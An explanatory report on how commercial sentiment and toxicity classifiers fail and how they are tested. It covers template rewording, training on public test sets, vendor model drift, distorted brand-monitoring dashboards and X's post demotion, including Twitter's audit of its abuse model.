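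Even a test with thousands of sentences only shows how a classifier handles sentences like those in the test. The template "I am a {group} {noun}" expresses no opinion, so its score starts near zero and can shift somewhat without changing the label. Suppose the word "gay" lowers a service's score by 0.2, and a customer treats scores above 0.25 as positive and below -0.25 as negative. "I am a gay man" would score about -0.2 and still be labelled neutral. But a favourable review that mentions a gay couple could fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and be labelled neutral instead of positive.

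The 2025 audit found that moderation services from the same three companies rely on identity terms. The audit tested different products on a different task, so its finding doesn't contradict the sentiment services' earlier pass. Even if a vendor's sentiment service passes a test for a fault, customers should not assume that its moderation service is free of that fault.

### Rewording the test

A test's result can depend on how its author phrased the template. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to score sentiment and ran it on seven of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates. They then reworded the templates in 40 ways, for example changing "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". For each version, they checked whether the model scored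 sentences about men or sentences about women significantly higher.

Six of the seven original templates showed higher scores for men, and one showed no significant difference. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 gave a different result from the original. The gap stopped being significant in nine, became significant in three and reversed in favour of women in one.

The count of 13 out of 40 makes these changes look more alarming than they are, because a gap can stop being significant after only a small change, and only one rewording reversed the direction of the gap. Two templates gave the same result in all 12 of their rewordings. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. One version of "[Person] feels [emotion]" describes the situation the person is dealing with instead of the person's mood. A company that tested this model with only one wording could have missed the gap, but it would probably have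 reached the right conclusion if it had tried several.

Rewording the templates changed the toxicity results more. Seshadri and colleagues trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on five of Jigsaw's templates and 43 rewordings. On Dixon and colleagues' measure of how unevenly errors fall across groups, rewording lowered the total for false positives by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, but raised the total for false negatives by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. A developer who used only the original templates would have underestimated how unevenly the classifier missed abuse of different groups. One template produced about 95% of the sentences, so the totals mostly reflect that template.

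*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings from a wider set of models and more varied rewordings.

### Pairs that don't test what they should

Many behavioural tests use pairs of sentences that the test's author expects to get the same score, or scores that differ in a known direction. If that expectation is wrong, failing the test doesn't show a fault in the model. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a 2021 study by Blodgett and others, examined four collections of sentences for measuring social bias. It found unstated assumptions, ambiguities and inconsistencies, and it was often unclear what a collection measured. None of the four was written for sentiment or toxicity classifiers, but tests of those classifiers have similar problems. For example, when Hartmann and colleagues swapped group names in real posts, the result was sometimes nonsense.

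Some CheckList tests check that a model's confidence does not fall when "really" is added to a sentence, or rise when "a little" is added. But a model can be certain that a lukewarm review is positive, so its confidence does not measure strength of feeling. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, add that some of these tests are almost impossible to fail. Their sentiment model's average confidence was already 0.97, so neither addition could raise it much.

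### Training on the tests

A developer whose model fails a test may add sentences like those in the test to the model's training data. The model will then do better on that test, but it may not have learned the general skill.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained BERT models on part of HateCheck and tested them on the rest. Training improved accuracy on individual tests and social groups left out of the training data, but not on whole classes of related tests left out, such as all those about negation. On real tweets, the models became significantly worse at detecting hate speech.

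For example, a Twitter user begged for a scholarship in a tweet with spaces between all the letters. A model rated the tweet 98% likely to be harmless before the extra training and 1% likely afterwards. HateCheck uses spaced-out letters only in hateful sentences, so the model had probably learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate.

The results on CheckList's sentiment tests were more encouraging. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) trained BERT on film reviews and then on CheckList sentences. The pass rates below are calculated from their published scores.

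| | Before CheckList training | After CheckList training |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences from tests used in training | 61% | 100% |
| Individual tests held back from training | 61% | 91% |
| Whole classes of tests held back from training | 61% | 80% |
| Accuracy on ordinary film reviews | 92% | 82% |

The model scored perfectly on familiar tests but improved much less on classes of tests it had not seen, and it became worse at judging real reviews. When the researchers mixed film reviews into the second round of training, accuracy on reviews stayed at 91%, but the pass rate on unseen classes was only 72%.

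A model can also pass every invariance test without any skill, by always giving the same label. Luz de Araujo and Roth saw almost exactly this when they trained a model only on invariance and directional tests. It labelled 95% of film reviews negative, although fewer than half were, and labelled almost none of CheckList's simple sentences negative. A company should therefore not rely on invariance tests alone.

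Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for now. Anyone can download CheckList and HateCheck, so a vendor could have trained on them, and customers cannot check whether it has. A customer can reduce this risk by writing some tests of its own and keeping them private.

### What nobody thought to test

Behavioural tests miss faults that testers don't think to look for. In Ribeiro and colleagues' controlled study, the six people who had no list of abilities to test checked how the model handled typos, vocabulary, synonyms and, in a few cases, who did what to whom. None of them tested negation or fairness, but people with the list did.

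Behavioural tests can also miss errors on words that their lists leave out. CheckList's sentiment tests swap the names of people and places but, as Luz de Araujo and Roth point out, not the names of organisations. A service that scored one airline's name lower than another's could pass every test and still distort a comparison between the two companies.

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, according to a 2023 study that Hartmann and colleagues cite in their history of the service. A long comment that began politely and ended with abuse could therefore get a low score. Jigsaw's published documentation did not mention the limit, and short test sentences could not reveal it.

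Some known faults are hard to test because the right answer depends on facts outside the text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". A stranger might send this to a child as part of grooming, while an older sibling might send the same words about a surprise present. A test that contains only the message therefore has no correct answer. HateCheck left out such cases, which keeps its labels reliable but prevents it from measuring how often missing context causes errors.

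### How well the tests cover the four failures

| Failure | Tests available | What they can catch | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | The same post in AAE and standard English | Scores that change with grammar or spelling | Posts lost at language detection, and meanings misread in both versions |
| Identity terms and reclaimed slurs | CheckList's identity sentences, HateCheck | Group names that change a label, and slurs flagged in every context | Small shifts in score, groups and slurs not on the list, and who is speaking |
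| Other languages | Multilingual HateCheck, HateCheckHIn, SEAHateCheck, and sentiment templates in four languages besides English | Hate missed or wrongly flagged in a given language, and sentiment scores that change with the group named | Most mixed-language posts, and praise or complaints lost in translation |
| Sarcasm | Contrasting sentences, such as "Great, another delay" and "Great, no delay" | Models that always count "great" as praise | Sarcasm that depends on context, and much sincere praise misread as sarcasm |

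Behavioural tests are best at catching errors on identity terms. A group's name is a single word, so a tester can change it without changing the rest of the sentence, and any change in the score must come from the name. Reclaimed slurs are harder to test because the right label depends on the speaker, and HateCheck's sentences make the friendly meaning clearer than many real posts do.

In languages other than English, behavioural tests are good at finding hate speech errors, provided native speakers write or check the sentences. They cover sentiment much less thoroughly. The sentiment templates check for bias between social groups, so they would not reveal that a service treats the Egyptian Arabic word for "great" as meaning "terrible".

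Dialect is hard to test with templates because speakers of African American English combine grammar, spelling, slang and tone in many ways, and a sentence with one habitual "be" tests only one of them. Rewriting whole posts captures more of this variety, but the rewrite may then differ from the original in tone as well as dialect.

Behavioural tests cover sarcasm least well. Each test sentence needs a known answer, so its author must make the sarcasm obvious. A service that passes can recognise obvious sarcasm, but the test would have to leave out tweets like those that human readers misjudged in *iSarcasm*.

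### In defence of the tests

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that their CheckList tests should "complement" existing datasets, and they listed problems the tests cannot directly detect, including wrong labels and biased annotators. The simple test sentences are meant to be easy, so a failure suggests a serious fault. The invariance and directional tests can also use real customer posts, which partly answers the complaint that templates don't resemble ordinary writing.

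This is a good reply to most of the objections. A company that also checks accuracy on real posts would notice a model that labels everything negative, and a company that tests several wordings is less likely to be misled by a single template. The reply is weaker when someone adds up template results and presents the total as a measure of a model's bias. Seshadri and colleagues showed that such a total can more than double when the wording changes.

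### Why a pass expires

Vendors change the models behind their services, so an old result may not describe the current product. The clearest evidence comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers give a language model the first part of a sentence and check whether its continuation is toxic. The collection's original toxicity scores came from Perspective in or before September 2020.

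Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023. They report that the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, but their published counts, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46%. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to about 5,000. The text had not changed, so the difference came from Perspective. Nobody checked the new scores against human labels, so the fall could mean fewer false positives, more missed abuse or both.

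Changes in Perspective also affected comparisons between other products. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, used Perspective to rank 37 models by how often they produced toxic text. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' saved outputs in April 2023, only about six months after HELM began, and 24 models changed rank. One of OpenAI's models rose from 35th to 23rd.

Sentiment services also change over time. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same reviews to services from Google, Amazon and Baidu in 2020, 2021 and 2022. About 10% of Amazon's labels for film reviews changed between tests, while its accuracy moved by only about one percentage point. Each review was either positive or negative, so every changed label either corrected a mistake or made a new one. Since accuracy barely moved, roughly half of the changes must have been new mistakes. A customer who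 tracked only accuracy would have missed most of these changes.

Amazon's service also tended to become more confident about English text and less confident about Chinese. A company that had people check low-confidence labels could have ended up reviewing more Chinese text and less English, even where the labels stayed the same.

### Other ways to find errors

**Natural posts labelled by the community** are the best evidence on dialect and reclaimed slurs, because the labels come from people who understand the language. Dorn and colleagues found many of the false reports of anger in AAE tweets this way. The method is slow and expensive, especially for rare kinds of text such as hate speech. Natural posts also differ in many ways at once, so a tester can see that a model makes errors but not which words cause them. To find out, the tester can change one word at a time in the posts the model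 got wrong.

**Mining a system's own errors** means collecting the texts it misclassified and looking for words that appear in them unusually often, as Twitter did with one of its abuse models. This can reveal words that no tester would have listed. But somebody must first identify the mistakes. Users may report some of them, such as the removal of a harmless post, but they won't report sarcasm that a dashboard has counted as praise.

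**Tests written with language models** can cover more cases than one person would think of. Seshadri and colleagues recommend AdaTest, a 2022 tool in which a language model and a person write tests together. The person's role matters because many of the failures in Cho and colleagues' automatic tests were not real faults. A language model may also write poor African American English, or miss the same meanings as the classifier it is testing.

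**Continuous audits** show when earlier test results are out of date. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend regularly rescoring a fixed control set of texts. If the scores change, the service has changed, and the older results need replacing. A company could build its control set from the behavioural tests that matter most to it and run it every month.

Regular testing need not cost much. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling. It groups labelled examples by correct answer and difficulty, then draws more queries from the groups where the service's answers vary most. The saving matters more for expensive services such as speech recognition than for sentiment analysis. In 2022, according to *HAPI*, 10,000 sentiment queries cost $2.50 from Google and $0.75 from Amazon. The main expense in testing sentiment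 analysis is paying people to write and label good examples.

An audit also requires the service to be running. Before Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to compare new classifiers with those scores, but not to test whether rewording a sentence changes Perspective's score.

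## Brand and reputation monitoring

Social listening tools turn the sentiment labels on a brand's mentions into figures that managers act on. Meltwater (2019) wrote on its engineering blog that most customers of its tool look at sentiment trends on a dashboard or in a report.

### Scores, alerts and complaint lists

Net sentiment, a common summary measure, subtracts negative mentions from positive ones, but vendors calculate it differently. YouScan's *What is NSR and how is it calculated* divides the difference by the number of positive and negative mentions, so 1,000 positive and 150 negative mentions give a score of 74 on a scale from -100 to 100. Symanto's *What is Net Sentiment?* also includes neutral results in the total it divides by. If the same brand also had 3,850 neutral mentions, Symanto's method would give it a score of 17.

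Praise for one brand can also count as praise for another. According to Meltwater's *Assigning Sentiment*, every brand named in a sentence gets the sentence's overall sentiment. In Meltwater's example, "Coca Cola is the best, I don't like Pepsi" counts as positive for Pepsi.

Customers can also set alerts. Medianet's *Monitoring alerts* suggests rules such as "more than 10 negative mentions per day" or a 20% weekly rise in negative mentions. Cision's *Best Practices* recommends escalating when sentiment worsens while the number of mentions rises. In Cision's sample timeline, staff assess the problem after 15 minutes, issue a first public statement after 45 and hold an executive Q&A after two hours. A false alarm can therefore take up senior managers' time.

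Some tools also sort individual messages. Sprout Social lets a company write a rule that sends negative messages to a support agent. A message that matches no rule becomes a support case only if an employee creates the case by hand.

In a count of complaints, a missed complaint and a post wrongly flagged as one cancel out, but when agents work through a list of flagged posts, the first error leaves a customer without a reply and the second wastes an agent's time.

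### How unequal errors change the total

Suppose 20 of every 100 posts about a brand are angry, and the software catches 80% of them. The table shows what a dashboard would report at false positive rates of 25% and 60%.

| | False positive rate of 25% | False positive rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Angry posts caught | 16 | 16 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 20 | 48 |
| Anger shown on the dashboard | 36% | 64% |
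| Share of flags that are wrong | 56% | 75% |
| Anger shown if true anger rises from 20% to 30% | 41.5% | 66% |

The two false positive rates come from Dorn and colleagues, who measured them for anger in one research model, SpanEmo, on tweets with little AAE and on AAE-heavy tweets. The other figures are assumptions, although SpanEmo did catch about 80% of emotions on average. Commercial tools may have very different error rates, but some also detect anger. Brandwatch, for example, labels mentions with one of six emotions, including anger, and estimates that its labels are 60% to 70% accurate.

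The group with the higher false positive rate looks much angrier on the dashboard, but a real rise in its anger is harder to see. When true anger rises by 10 points, the dashboard figure rises by only 2 points for this group, compared with 5.5 for the other (last row of the table), because the software was already flagging most of this group's calm posts.

A company that knows the error rates can correct the dashboard figure by subtracting the false positive rate, then dividing by the difference between the share of angry posts caught and the false positive rate. For the second group, that gives (64 - 60) / (80 - 60), or 20%, the true figure. But the company needs separate error rates for each group, which requires posts labelled by people who understand the dialect. If it applied the other group's 25% false positive rate to AAE-heavy posts, the corrected figure would be 71%, further from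 the truth than the original 64%.

### When errors cancel in a trend

A tool with constant error rates can still show whether anger is rising or falling, though its dashboard figure understates the change. This holds as long as the same kinds of people post about the same subjects and the vendor doesn't change its model.

The trend becomes misleading when the mix of speakers changes. Suppose a brand gets 1,000 posts a week, of which 10% are AAE-heavy, with the error rates above. The tool labels 388 posts as angry. A new advertising campaign then raises the AAE-heavy share to 40%, and the tool labels 472 as angry. This 22% increase would trigger an alert set for a 20% weekly rise, although 200 posts were actually angry in both weeks. If the campaign also increased the number of posts, the result would meet Cision's condition for escalation.

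Other changes in the mix of mentions can have similar effects. For example, if more of a brand's mentions come from Reddit and fewer from reviews, the tool may count more sarcastic complaints as praise.

### A faulty batch

Polli and Santonocito (2024), in *Reputation at Risk*, checked a listening tool's labels after a crisis at a company that had sold a defective batch of fermentation products. Digital Trails, a public relations agency, used Meltwater in 2022 to collect a year of mentions from Britain, the United States and France. The researchers removed duplicates, then labelled the remaining 2,567 mentions by hand with a senior member of the agency's staff. The agency's expert settled disagreements.

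| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Not rated | Irrelevant to the company | No longer accessible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltwater | 161 | 2,358 | 12 | 36 | – | – |
| Hand labels | 179 | 2,069 | 4 | – | 59 | 256 |

Meltwater and the researchers often labeled individual mentions differently, although their totals look similar. Meltwater matched 94% of the neutral mentions but mislabeled 68% of the positive ones. Both therefore labeled only about 57 mentions positive, roughly a third of those that Meltwater called positive.

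Meltwater missed all four negative mentions, which explicitly referred to the faulty batch. The twelve mentions it did flag as negative were all flagged wrongly, so an employee who read only those would have seen no negative mentions. Four mentions are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. A tool that caught half of all negative mentions would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. One passage in the paper also implies that Meltwater missed five negative mentions rather than four.

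Meltwater correctly classified roughly 89% of the mentions that the researchers labelled positive, neutral or negative. A tool that labelled everything neutral would have correctly classified about 92%. Net sentiment, calculated with YouScan's formula, was 86 with Meltwater's labels and 96 with the hand labels. Even perfect labels would have produced a very high score, because praise far outnumbered the four complaints.

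Meltwater clearly mislabelled some positive mentions. It labelled a French tweet as neutral although the writer thanked the company and added hearts. It labelled a cheerful tweet about the sound of "little yeastie hard at work" as negative, perhaps because of the words "little" and "hard".

Other cases are more debatable. The researchers counted podcasts the company had sponsored, and pages from its own website, as positive. A manager who wants to know what customers think might leave these out, so the 68% figure probably overstates how often Meltwater misread customers' praise. Meltwater's current model is adapted from BERT and may perform differently from the version used in 2022.

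### Four services, four readings

A company's sentiment figures also depend on which vendor it chooses. *Engineers, Aware! Commercial Tools Disagree on Social Media Sentiment* (Jung, Salminen and Jansen, 2022) tested the sentiment services of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft on the same 5,880 news stories and 60,000 comments from a news organization's social media accounts.

After the researchers excluded items that Amazon or Microsoft labeled "mixed", all four services agreed on only 46.6% of the remaining items. If every item has one correct label, at least one service was wrong each time they disagreed. The researchers could not tell which services were wrong because they had no human labels for this collection.

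The table shows the results for comments on Twitter. The last two columns apply YouScan's and Symanto's formulas to the published percentages.

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Net sentiment, without neutrals | Net sentiment, with neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.6% | 33.9% | 17.2% | -44 | -27 |
| Google | 60.6% | 11.7% | 27.7% | -37 | -33 |
| IBM | 55.8% | 20.3% | 23.9% | -40 | -32 |
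| Microsoft | 45.3% | 24.3% | 22.7% | -33 | -23 |

A brand that switched from Amazon's sentiment classifier to Google's could see its share of negative comments rise by 16 percentage points without any change in opinion. Amazon's labels give the lowest net sentiment if the formula excludes neutral comments, and Google's give the lowest if it includes them.

The researchers' threshold accounts for part of Google's result. They treated any score above zero as positive and any below zero as negative, whereas Google suggests 0.25 as a starting point for "clearly positive". A wider neutral band would have produced fewer positive and negative labels.

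The services agreed far more often on film reviews, at 85%, but that figure excludes the reviews that Amazon or Microsoft had classified as mixed, which made up 85% of the total.

Jung and colleagues labelled the news collection in December 2019 and again in April 2021. On average, 70.3% of the labels stayed the same. IBM's service kept 96.1% of its labels, while Microsoft's kept only 54.2%, partly because Microsoft had added a label for uncertain cases. A company that tracked sentiment about its brand over those 16 months could have mistaken a software update for a change in customer opinion.

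### Vendors' claims and independent checks

Vendors advertise very different levels of accuracy. Brandwatch's *Sentiment in Engage* estimates 60% to 75% for most searches and notes that two people agree about a tweet's sentiment only 80% of the time. Brand24's *Sentiment filter* gives 95%. Mentionlytics claims up to 99% and says its tool recognizes irony, whereas Sprout Social warns that sarcasm remains difficult for every sentiment tool. High accuracy means little without details of the test, since labelling all of the fermentation company's mentions neutral would have been 92% accurate.

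Two recent studies compared software with human labelling. *Insights from social media into public perspectives on investigative genetic genealogy* (Huston, Madden and colleagues, 2025) tested Brandwatch's October 2022 model on 505 tweets about a police method that identifies suspects through relatives in DNA databases. *Comparing human vs. machine-assisted analysis to develop a new approach* (2026) tested computer-assisted labelling on 5,196 free-text responses rather than social media posts.

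| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Net sentiment, without neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA tweets, Brandwatch | 4.4% | 74.8% | 20.8% | -65 |
| DNA tweets, people | 33.3% | 49.3% | 17.4% | 31 |
| Free-text responses, software | 44% | 36% | 20% | 38 |
| Free-text responses, people | 47% | 7% | 39% | 9 |

In the last row, people labelled a further 7% of the responses ambiguous.

The tweets' net score was favourable under the human labels but strongly unfavourable under Brandwatch's. Huston and colleagues report that the two sets of labels matched on 55.7% of the tweets, although their published count, 271 of 505, gives 53.7%. Labelling every tweet neutral would have matched the human labels on 49.3%.

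The tweets' subject is probably the cause, since many celebrated the solving of terrible crimes and the researchers had expected words about murder to lower the scores. The tool's default to neutral may also have added to the problem. According to *Association Between X/Twitter and Prescribing Behavior During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which also used Brandwatch, the software labels a tweet neutral when its confidence in a positive or negative label is too low.

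The software in the second study made the opposite mistake, finding only about half as much negative opinion as people did, which made the respondents look more satisfied than they were. It was 72% accurate overall, compared with 82% agreement between the human experts. A correction designed for one subject or kind of text may therefore make the figures worse for another.

A correct sentiment label can still misrepresent what someone thinks of a product. Huston and colleagues also recorded each writer's view of the police method and found that 54.1% of the tweets supported it, while 33.3% had a positive tone. Similarly, a customer who writes furiously about a burglary may be pleased with the alarm that stopped it.

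Neither study tested a listening tool built on a current large language model. Such a tool might be more accurate overall and still have unequal errors. In Dorn and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini's false positive rates for anger were roughly 6% on tweets with little AAE and 18% on AAE-heavy ones. Under the same assumptions as before, a dashboard would show about 21% anger for the low-AAE group and 30% for the AAE-heavy group. These figures are much closer to the truth than SpanEmo's 36% and 64%, but a manager could still conclude that anger was about 1.4 times as common in the AAE-heavy group.

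### Documented and inferred harm

None of these studies measured whether brand monitoring has harmed AAE speakers or any named social group, though other studies may have. They found wrong labels and misleading totals, but did not examine how these errors affected customers.

The best-documented business consequence is extra work. Digital Trails needed accurate labels to plan its client's recovery, so people had to check all 2,567 mentions. They found the four negative ones, and Polli and Santonocito do not report any lost sales or unanswered customers. In the study of free-text responses, machine-assisted coding took 5 hours, compared with 255 for fully human analysis, but people then spent another 40 hours refining the sentiment categories.

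There is also direct evidence that some sentiment tools misread AAE. In a project abstract published by the Social Science Research Council, Kimberly Baxter and Maxine Van Doren cite a 2020 study in which a sentiment dictionary scored AAE text more negatively than mainstream English text with the same intent. They proposed building an AAE sentiment dictionary to address the problem. They call the misreading linguistic discrimination, but their abstract does not trace its effects on customers.

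Classifier errors may cause companies to ignore complaints, although this harm is inferred. If a company sends only negative messages to its support agents, a sarcastic complaint labelled positive may never reach one. The same could happen to a complaint that loses its "not" in translation, or to a short post in African American English that the software mistakes for another language and discards.

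For AAE posts that do reach the classifier, the measured errors are mostly in the opposite direction, with friendly messages more likely to be classified as angry. Such a message might end up in a complaints queue. Sprout Social also has a "High Brand Risk" label for incoming messages. The customer might get a quicker reply or a more defensive one, and no study has compared these outcomes.

Another inferred harm is that a company comparing neighbourhoods or advertising campaigns could wrongly decide that Black customers dislike a product and stop marketing it to them. Models predicted higher levels of anger for Black neighbourhoods in Los Angeles, which makes this error plausible. The case is weaker for brands whose customers often mention being gay, Muslim or disabled, because the evidence that commercial sentiment services are biased against such mentions is older and more mixed.

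Companies can prevent some of these errors by checking labels before acting on them. Meltwater lets users correct up to 500 labels at a time. But staff who check only the mentions labeled negative will remove false alarms without finding any missed complaints. In the earlier example, this would lower both groups' figures to 16%, which would remove the false difference between them but underestimate the anger in both.

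Wrong sentiment labels don't affect alerts that only count mentions. Meltwater's *Get started with alerts* gives the example of a cosmetics brand whose mentions jump from a usual 200 to 500 within an hour. An employee must then read some of them to learn whether people are angry or delighted. If the company filters the alert by sentiment, an option described in Emplifi's *Crisis Management and Spike Alerts in Listening*, wrong labels can affect it again.

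A company that already knows what went wrong can search for mentions of the fault directly. All four negative mentions of the fermentation company referred to the incident, so a search for the product's name with words such as "faulty" or "batch" might have found them, whatever their sentiment labels.

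## Ranking, visibility and filtering of posts

A social media platform can use a toxicity score to reduce a post's audience without deleting it. Twitter, now X, described its version of this approach in 2023 under the slogan "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach". Twitter's notes on the code it published that year list possible responses to a post, including dropping it from view, covering it with a warning and passing a signal to the ranking system.

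### Four actions short of deletion

A platform can exclude a high-scoring post from recommendations. The author's followers can still see the post, but the platform doesn't show it to strangers.

It can also place a reply lower in a conversation. In a thread with hundreds of replies, few people scroll to the bottom.

Some sites hold a post until a moderator has read it, as those using Coral's comment software did. This delays harmless posts too, which matters most where feeds favour new posts. Bekavac and Mayer found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), for example, that X's main feed drops anything more than 48 hours old. On a platform with that rule, a post held for a day would lose half the time it could appear in the feed.

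The mildest action is a warning before the author posts. *Reconsidering Tweets*, a 2022 study by Katsaros and others, reports that such warnings reduced offensive content on Twitter. A false alarm delays the author by only a few seconds, but someone whose everyday dialect repeatedly triggers warnings may post less.

Users notice a warning, but they may never learn that a platform has demoted their post or left it out of recommendations. Their complaints can therefore reveal wrongful deletions much more easily than wrongful demotions.

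### Twitter's audit of its own model

The most detailed public evidence on demotion comes from inside Twitter. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited the company's model for detecting "marginal abuse" in English. Twitter used this term for posts that might hurt people but didn't break its rules, such as insults to someone's intelligence or malicious swearing.

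The model gave every English tweet a score from 0 to 1. If the score was above a threshold, Twitter did not recommend the tweet to people who didn't follow its author. Twitter also used the score to help rank replies and to decide when to show a warning before posting. It did not use the score to remove tweets.

#### Finding the words that went with errors

Yee and colleagues started from the model's mistakes instead of testing a list of words chosen in advance, so they didn't need to collect or guess users' race, religion or sexual orientation.

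The researchers took tweets from April to August 2021. Five people had already labelled each tweet, and the majority decided whether it was abusive. The researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions at the recommendation threshold and marked the false positives.

Yee and colleagues then trained a second, much simpler model to predict from a tweet's words whether it was one of those false positives. This model gave high weights to words that were typical of false positives. They looked through the 350 highest-weighted words in the 6,313-word vocabulary and sorted many of them into groups by hand.

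| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identity terms | gay, trans, black, white, muslim, jewish, deaf, woman, man |
| Reclaimed slurs and insults | a form of the n-word, slut, hoe, fat |
| Possible counter-speech | racist, privileged |
| Countries and regions | palestine, ethiopia, russia, china |
| Political identities | republican, democrat, conservative, feminist, marxist |
| Politicians and political topics | trump, biden, vote, antifa |
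| Sexual terms | sex, virgin, penis |
| Swearing used as grammar or emphasis | ass, fuckin |
| Current events | taliban, abortion, cop |

Some of these words, including "gay" and "deaf", were already in the set that Jigsaw used to test Perspective, but others, such as "islam", "jew" and "girl", were not. The political words come from both the left and the right, so the false positives were not confined to posts about marginalized groups.

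A high weight doesn't prove that a word caused the errors. "Vote", for example, may appear in heated arguments whose other words raised the score. The weights also don't show how often the model wrongly flagged harmless tweets containing each word, and the audit doesn't report those rates.

The method finds common problems better than rare ones. It excluded words that appeared in fewer than about one tweet in 5,000, which would leave out much of a small community's slang. Yee and colleagues also warn that most English tweets came from the United States and Britain, so the list probably leans towards Western concerns.

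#### Adding harmless examples

Part of the problem was the way Twitter chose its training tweets. It selected some at random, favouring those that many people had viewed, and about 2% of these were abusive. It selected others because the existing model had scored them highly or users seemed likely to report them, and about 30% of these were abusive. Words that raised a tweet's score under the existing model therefore appeared in abusive tweets more often in the training data than on Twitter itself. A new model trained on this data could inherit the existing model's bias against those words.

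Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets that contained the affected words, and roughly four in five of these tweets were harmless. The tweets covered identity terms, reclaimed slurs, counter-speech, countries and swearing used for emphasis. The researchers left political and sexual words for later work.

They measured the effect with the three AUC metrics that Borkan and colleagues proposed. The most relevant is BPSN AUC, where a low value suggests false positives on tweets containing a given word.

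| | Original model | With added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst word, BPSN AUC | 0.317 | 0.264 |
| Gap between best and worst word, subgroup AUC | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Gap between best and worst word, BNSP AUC | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| Typical spread between words, BPSN AUC | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Overall AUC on a random sample of tweets | 0.963 | 0.961 |

The gap in BPSN AUC narrowed by about a sixth, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But the typical spread between words hardly changed, so the words at the extremes account for most of the improvement. BPSN AUC rose for some words and fell for others, and Yee and colleagues found no significant link between this difference and the amount of training data for a word or the share of that data that was abusive. They could not calculate margins of error for the gaps, so some of the narrowing may be chance. They judged the new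 model better than the old one but called the gains in fairness minimal.

The audit also treated the majority label as correct. Human readers often misjudge African American English and reclaimed slurs too, so the audit may have missed many of the errors on them.

### From a wrong score to a smaller audience

Twitter's audit measured classification errors, but not how many views or followers people lost because of them. Yee and colleagues name both losses as possible harms.

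An author's loss of views would depend on how many of their harmless posts the model wrongly excludes from recommendations and how much of their audience comes from recommendations. Suppose two writers each get 40% of their views from people who don't follow them, all through recommendations, and the model wrongly excludes 2% of one writer's posts and 10% of the other's. If views are spread evenly across posts, the first writer would lose 0.8% of their total views and the second would lose 4%.

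| | 2% of posts excluded | 10% of posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Views lost, if 40% come from recommendations | 0.8% | 4% |
| Views lost, if 90% come from recommendations | 1.8% | 9% |
| New followers lost, if all come from recommendations | 2% | 10% |

These figures are invented, and they assume that the excluded posts would have been as popular as the rest. In this example, the same error rate hurts a newcomer more than an established writer, because a newcomer has few followers and depends on recommendations. The difference could grow over time, since each follower the newcomer fails to gain would have seen later posts.

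Most evidence from real users concerns deleted posts. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, a 2021 study by Haimson and others, examines removals reported by conservative, transgender and Black social media users. Yee and colleagues cite it as evidence that moderation penalizes counter-speech from marginalized communities. A high number of removals does not by itself show a high number of classifier errors, because some of the posts may have broken the rules and human moderators may have removed some without a classifier. Surveys also can't capture a loss of reach that users never noticed.

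Experiments on ranking have mostly measured effects on readers. In their history of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others that removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds. The participants spent less time on the sites, looked at less content and saw fewer advertisements. A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose revenue, which gives it a reason to hide fewer of them. The result doesn't show how hiding posts affects the people who wrote them.

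*Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) also studied readers, using a month of data from November 2021. Marginally abusive posts made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw in ranked timelines, but these people tended to see more posts altogether, so they saw more marginal abuse in total.

None of this work connects a wrong toxicity score to an author's reach or income. On a platform that pays authors according to their views, wrongly excluded posts would presumably earn less. A platform could measure the loss by exempting a random sample of high-scoring posts from demotion and having people who understand the language pick out the harmless ones. It could then compare how many views those posts got with the number for similar demoted posts. Outside researchers can't run this test because they don't control the ranking.

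### What X has published since

The 2022 audit is a poor guide to how X ranks posts now. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code. Much less is therefore known about its competitors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company is merging large language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but that statement doesn't show whether or how those systems use a toxicity score.

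#### The 2025 code

Bekavac and Mayer studied the code that X released in 2025 by tracing each decision in the finished feed back to the software behind it. The files still contained an abuse classifier from 2023, but no part of the released system used it. Someone who only searched the files for "abuse" could have concluded that X still relied on the classifier.

The 2025 code also lets Grok, X's large language model, attach 13 kinds of label to each post. Four filters can then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. These filters are off in the published settings, but X can use different settings on the live site, so the code doesn't show whether they run there.

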